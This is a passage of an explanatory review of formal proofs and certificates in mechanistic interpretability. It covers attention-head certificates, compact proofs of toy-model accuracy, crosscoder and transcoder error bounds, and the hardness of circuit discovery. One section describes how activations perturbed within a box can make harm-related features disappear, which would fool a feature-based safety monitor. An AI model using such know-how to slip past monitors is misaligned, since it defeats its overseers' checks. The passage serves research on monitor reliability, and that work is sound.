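Certificates can reveal differences between heads that appear to do the same job. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect repeated names. With $\epsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's top position on all 60 prompts and the other's on only one. A missing certificate does not prove instability, but the bounds for this layer are nearly tight on average, so most of the gap probably reflects a real difference in stability. The head certified only once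 also attended to the repeated name on only 36 of the 60 unaltered prompts.

However, a head with stable attention is not necessarily important. In a tiny model with two heads, the head with more certificates was less useful because the task required attention to change with the input. Across 20 trained copies, removing the more stable head left an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% when the head to remove was chosen by its gradient.

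Many of the certificates for later layers are not full proofs, because the method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and only estimates a limit on the resulting error. It bases the estimate on 30 sampled points and adds a safety margin. When the team used a similar estimate for GPT-2's next-token predictions, a safety factor of 1.5 let through two false certificates, so they raised it to 2. A proven limit also exists, but in a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate with its margin.

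Some published results also contradict each other. For the first layer of GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues certified 95.4% of the claims about attention shares at $\epsilon = 0.001$, but only 89.0% survived attacks. At 0.005, they certified 85.4% and only 44.8% survived. No attack can break a valid certificate, so either the certificates or the measurements must be wrong. The paper attributes the gap to attacks that succeeded against certified claims, but also reports that no certificate was unsound. The four-layer test model has a similar problem in its last layer, where they certified 34 of 40 top positions and only 32 survived. The first-layer results for top positions are more credible because they rely on a formula rather than sampling and are consistent with the attacks.

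### What does a small change mean for text?

Slightly changing the brightness of some pixels gives another possible image, so a region around an image contains many inputs that a vision network could receive. In a language model, though, each token has a fixed embedding, and a nearby vector usually doesn't belong to any token.

Zhang and colleagues measured these gaps in BERT-tiny. Even the two closest of its 30,522 token embeddings differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, and for half the tokens the nearest neighbour is more than 0.106 away. A region with a radius of 0.002 therefore contains infinitely many vectors but only one text. The radius would have to be 15 times larger to include even the closest swap of one token for another. Certification becomes difficult at much smaller radii than that. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the share of certified top positions drops from 70.2% at a radius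 of 0.001 to 9.6% at 0.005.

Vectors that match no token can still matter, because someone with access to a model's internals can insert them directly, as some attacks and training methods do. A certificate for a small region limits the effect of such changes, but it doesn't show whether a head would behave the same way if an ordinary user replaced "big" with "large".

Zhang and colleagues also tried regions that each contain five paraphrases of equal length and everything between them. One head in BERT-tiny kept a certified top position in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and another did so in 0% to 57%. But nearly all points in such a region still match no text, and a researcher could check the five sentences by running the model on them.

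Somani's list of 1,280 prompts has the opposite limitation. Every prompt is a real text, but the proof covers only the prompts on the list. The quotation task needs a domain between these extremes, such as every string with one opening quotation mark and up to twenty other tokens. None of the four projects proves a claim about a pretrained language model over a domain like that.

| Work | Object | Domain | Proved | Only measured |
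|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | circuits in vision networks | small regions around given images, or ranges of patches | the circuit's output stays close to the network's | circuit sizes and running times |
| Somani | a circuit in an altered GPT-2-sized model | 1,280 prompts, with small changes to the final residual vector | equivalence to a program, invariance, edge necessity and robustness | the model's general quality and its remaining bypass |
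| Andric | copies of the blocks in language models | ten prompts in the main TinyLlama test | a general theorem about how block errors add up | the block errors and the match in perplexity |
| Zhang and colleagues | attention heads in BERT-tiny and GPT-2 | embeddings within 0.0005 to 0.005 of one prompt's | the top position in the first layer | the error limits used for later layers |

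## Can an explanation support a proof about a whole model, and what stops it scaling?

For some toy transformers, researchers have proved how often the whole model is right across every possible input, using their knowledge of the mechanism to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements of the form

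$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b.$$

Here $M$ is the model, $D$ is a distribution over inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$, and $f$ is a score. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least $b$.

A compact proof consists of a program that computes a bound $b$ from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, $b$ is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The explanation guides the design of the program, for example the choice of which inputs to handle together. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound uselessly low, but not false. Nearly all of the proof's length comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations.

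### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the main experiment, a model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The team trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running a model on all of them takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the model works and quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

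The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 increases its attention score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 20, 23, 21, 22, the 23 gets about 71% of the attention, but in 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 gets only about 53%. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

This knowledge greatly reduces the number of lists to check. Let $w_i$ be the attention weight of number $i$ before normalisation, and let $g_i$ be the amount by which attending only to that number would favour a particular wrong answer over the right one. The wrong answer's lead is

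$$\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The denominator is positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters. In the list 50, 20, 30, 40, the numbers 20 and 30 contribute $w_{20}g_{20} + w_{30}g_{30}$, which is at most twice the larger of the two terms. Replacing both numbers with the one that does more harm therefore gives a list that is at least as difficult. If the model is right on 50, 20, 20, 40 and on 50, 30, 30, 40, it must also be right on the original list. (This leaves out the small effects of position, for which the proof assumes the worst order.)

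The program now only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the head's query comes from its position. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

Shorter proofs examine parts of the model separately and assume the worst for each, instead of checking every combination of three numbers. For example, the program can calculate the most harm that the path around the head could do for any last number, then assume it does that much on every list. This makes the bound looser, because the worst cases for different parts may never occur together.

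Rearranging a sum before bounding its terms separately recovers some of the loss. Suppose the total is $f(y) + g(y,z)$, where $f$ is 10 for $y=0$ and 0 for $y=1$, while $g$ is between −1 and 1 for $y=0$ and between 9 and 11 for $y=1$. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, although the true minimum is 9. If we first move the average of $g$ for each $y$ (0 for $y=0$, 10 for $y=1$) into the first term, that term is always 10. The remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9. In the shorter proofs, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with roughly the same amount of computation.

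| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check lists with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Examine parts separately, with the trick | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Examine parts separately, without the trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also approximate attention scores and the path around the head | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |

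The approximations in the last row saved little work, because the program still had to multiply out the matrices that copy the chosen number. Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies this number, but not how these matrices do so.

### Using proofs to grade explanations

The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, given the structure used in the proof. Brute force leaves 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ lists, or $2^{30}$ values. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained, so they rely on more understanding of the mechanism.

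The bound is tighter when the explanation fits the model better. Some of the proofs assume that a single direction determines the attention scores. These proofs gave higher bounds for models where that assumption was closer to true, even when the proofs were the same length.

Proof length and the tightness of the bound can therefore be used together to grade an explanation. Both are needed, because brute force gives a perfect bound without any explanation, and a very short proof can establish the useless bound that accuracy is at least zero. This grade avoids one weakness of ordinary faithfulness scores, which depend on the values researchers choose for the patches, because a compact proof in effect assumes the most harmful values for the unexplained parts. But the rewriting trick shows that the grade also depends on the proof writer's skill, so a low bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation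 is poor.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they account for many qualities of a good explanation. The contradictory explanations they discuss concern networks trained on group composition, such as combining two symmetries of a tetrahedron. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a new explanation for such networks and converts it and earlier ones into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with more compact proofs, which is a better reason to prefer it than how plausible it sounds.

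### An MLP that approximates an integral

The model for finding the largest number has no MLP, so proofs about it avoid one of the main difficulties of language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Its attention is constant, and its MLP has 512 neurons. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but could confirm the description only by running the MLP on every input.

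Yip and colleagues found that the neurons jointly approximate an integral. For numbers $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ and a frequency $k$ (a multiple of $2\pi/59$), this integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. If this is right, the angle in a neuron's output weights should be twice the angle in its input weights. The team found that this holds almost exactly.

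The explanation lets researchers bound the MLP's error from the weights alone. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width $w$ whose height matches the curve at its midpoint is off by at most $w^2/2$. With 100 evenly spaced neurons of one frequency, the total error would be at most about 0.2, while the integral can reach 2/3. The team obtained useful error bounds this way without running the MLP on all $59^2$ inputs, and its interpretation also held for 150 other trained transformers. But these bounds measure how closely the MLP matches the integral, not how often the complete model is right.

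The integral also doesn't explain everything, because the model multiplies it by $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$. This factor is close to zero for some pairs of numbers $a$ and $b$, so frequency $k$ contributes almost nothing for those pairs. Yip and colleagues found that the model compensates with secondary frequencies twice as high.

### Building proofs from crosscoders

Researchers had to design all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) outlines how to construct such a proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. The bounds on the reconstruction errors add up from layer to layer, as in BlockCert's theorem. The paper introduces a way to predict each layer's activations, and to bound the error of that prediction, by treating features separately.

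For each MLP neuron, the prediction uses only the feature with the strongest effect on that neuron. Suppose one feature contributes 5 to a neuron's input and another contributes −4. The true output after ReLU is 1, but the prediction is 5, an error of 4 from ignoring the second feature. The size of the ignored contributions therefore measures how strongly the features interact.

In the main experiment, on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total contribution to a typical neuron. Training crosscoders with a penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, or to 80% with an increase of about 20%. When only the strongest feature was kept for each neuron and token in the second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance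 that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty.

Stronger penalties reduce how much performance the reconstruction recovers. At the setting that raised the share to 80%, the full reconstruction in the second layer recovered only half as much as it had without the penalty. But the features remained about equally easy to label. GPT-4o used their descriptions to predict whether they were active on a given token, with 88% sensitivity and 92% specificity, compared with 90% and 91% for an ordinary crosscoder.

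These results make a crosscoder more suitable for proofs, but they do not yet give a useful proof about the model. The bounds are informative for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. The paper also gives an explicit form of the interaction error only for MLPs. It has an initial version for attention and none for normalisation.

### When small errors add up

Gross and colleagues encountered the main difficulty even in their one-layer model. A single direction almost completely determines the attention scores, with a strength of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next direction, so ignoring the rest should add little error. However, the scores come from multiplying several matrices. The team approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error,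 which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would have given the actual error, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work.

They call this problem compounding structureless errors. The leftover errors look like noise, and a proof has to allow for any harmful combination of them that it can't rule out. Suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random, independent signs. Their sum is typically around 1, but a worst-case bound has to be 100. In a model with many layers, the bound can grow at each layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network don't build up, in which case better interpretability would not remove the obstacle.

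Explanations of large language models leave sizable errors. A worst-case proof based on Haiku's cross-layer transcoder, for example, would have to allow for reconstruction errors far larger than rounding noise.

### How large the errors of transcoders can be

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine this problem in sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open language models. Despite its title, the September 2026 paper doesn't prove that interpretability must fail. Its only formal proposition states that the proposed verification procedure is sound. If the procedure certifies a tolerance $\delta$ for a transcoder at layer $k$, then

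$$\lVert \text{MLP}_k(h) - \text{TC}_k(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H_k,$$

so no coordinate of the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region $H_k$. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is with its own input. The proposition assumes that the region is a box, with a separate range for each coordinate.

To build a box, they paraphrase a sentence, record the activations at one word and take the smallest box that contains them all. The box also includes many activations that no paraphrase produces. For example, if two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1). GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so there are an enormous number of such combinations.

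In the first experiment, they searched each box for the point that most changes the 20 most active features. When only one word was replaced by a synonym, the worst point kept about 11 of the 20 features for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, averaged over layers, compared with about 18 for GPT-2's transcoder and 15 for Gemma 2 2B's. The drops of 73% and 95% emphasised in the paper come from the least stable layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, which had the worst results of all.

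The paper's opening example is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Several biological features are active on the word "culture" in Gemma 2 2B, and the paper attributes their disappearance to a synonym swap. According to the appendix, though, Ladner and Althoff found the harmful activation by a gradient search inside a box. The example therefore doesn't show that changing "someone" to "somebody" would fool anyone monitoring these features. None of the overlap figures measures how often a real paraphrase would do so.

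The second experiment measured the largest difference between each stand-in and the part of the model it imitates. Both the certified limits and the largest errors found by direct search grew in later layers, so loose bounds are not the only cause of the growth. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the certified difference was below 1, but changes within the box moved the model's own activations by similar amounts.

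Training can reduce the worst errors. Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on errors anywhere in the box, which lowered the certified limit by about 90%. Retraining also cut the average number of active features on unaltered sentences from 74 to 14. Only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. In a separate test with very small boxes of radius 0.01, retraining raised the median limit from 11.0 to 30.4, so it can make the stand-in less accurate close to the original input.

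Features can be unstable even in an accurate stand-in, because it should reflect changes in the model's behaviour. GPT-2, for example, changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. It is therefore sensible to test a feature on real paraphrases before using it as a safety monitor, and to check whether the model's behaviour changes with the feature. If the feature disappears while the behaviour stays the same, the monitor is unreliable.

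A proof about the complete model would also have to show that every possible output of one layer fits inside the next layer's box. Ladner and Althoff have not shown this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, their box is about five times too small. They propose enlarging the boxes or retraining parts of the model, but either step can affect other layers.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if errors didn't accumulate, someone would still have to find the explanation used in the proof. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how difficult this is for MLPs, treating a circuit as a set of neurons.

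One problem they study is to find a circuit with at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the network on one input. A proposed circuit is easy to test by running it, but a network with only 100 neurons has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets of neurons. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Keeping the network shallow does not generally make the problem easier. Many circuit problems also remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one.

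A second difficulty arises when a circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even testing one candidate may require searching over inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that problems about one input and problems about all inputs differ in complexity. They think this partly explains why circuits can look faithful in experiments but fail elsewhere.

Other problems are easy, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit (one that needs at least one of its neurons) for a single input. If we remove neurons in a fixed order, the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so removing some neuron along the way must break the circuit. A binary search finds one such neuron in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. That neuron matters to this circuit, but the circuit may be much larger than the smallest explanation.

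NP-hardness concerns the worst possible networks, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues defend their worst-case approach by arguing that researchers don't yet know which assumptions would make these problems easy. They also think experiments suggest that real problems are at least as hard. But verifying neural networks is also NP-hard, as Ladner and Althoff point out, yet Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in small vision networks. The hardness results therefore rule out a fast method that always works, but useful methods may still exist for particular models. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to convert some circuit problems into standard problems that have good practical methods.

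A practical method may lack other useful guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with circuits that change when researchers use a different dataset to find them. Méloux and colleagues add that the number of possible interpretations of a circuit grows exponentially with its size, so most of the search for an explanation may remain after a circuit is found.

### What would a proof about honesty have to show?

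The template in Gross and colleagues' work applies to any property with a formal specification. The largest of four numbers is simple to specify, but honesty has no agreed formal definition. It can't just mean giving correct answers, because a model that repeats an error from its training data is mistaken rather than lying. The score $f$ would have to compare the answer with what the model internally treats as true, which interpretability research is itself supposed to discover.

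Suppose researchers used a linear readout of the activations to decide what a model treats as true, then proved that the model's answers always agreed with the readout. The proof would establish honesty only if the readout was right on every input the proof covered. The domain is also hard to specify. Gross and colleagues could give every list of four numbers equal weight, but there is no similarly obvious distribution over conversations.

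### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that "typical-case heuristic guarantees" might avoid the accumulation of worst-case errors, citing *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). The basic idea is to treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related. For the 10,000 errors above, such an estimate would put the size of the sum at around 1, compared with a worst case of 100.

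The estimate can be badly wrong if the errors are related in a way that nobody noticed. If a common cause gives half of the errors the same sign, that half alone adds up to 50. This risk may be acceptable when estimating average accuracy. It is much less acceptable when looking for inputs that cause harm, because an attacker would search for the cases in which the errors have the same sign.

People disagree about whether AI safety should depend on formal guarantees. In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), which Gross and colleagues cite as background, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The main attraction is that a proof covers every case in its domain, including cases that testers would never think to try. A sceptic can reply that the guarantee is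 only as good as the model of the world. A theorem that an AI system never causes a dangerous chemical reaction is of little use if the mathematical model leaves that reaction out.

The sceptics have the better case on whether current explanations can support proofs about whole language models. The crosscoder method already gives empty bounds for a model with 33 million parameters. But a guarantee can sometimes cover a model's output instead of the network. If a language model writes a sorting program, a verifier can check that program without examining the model's weights. This works only when the output has a clear specification, and it doesn't show whether the model will behave well on its next task.
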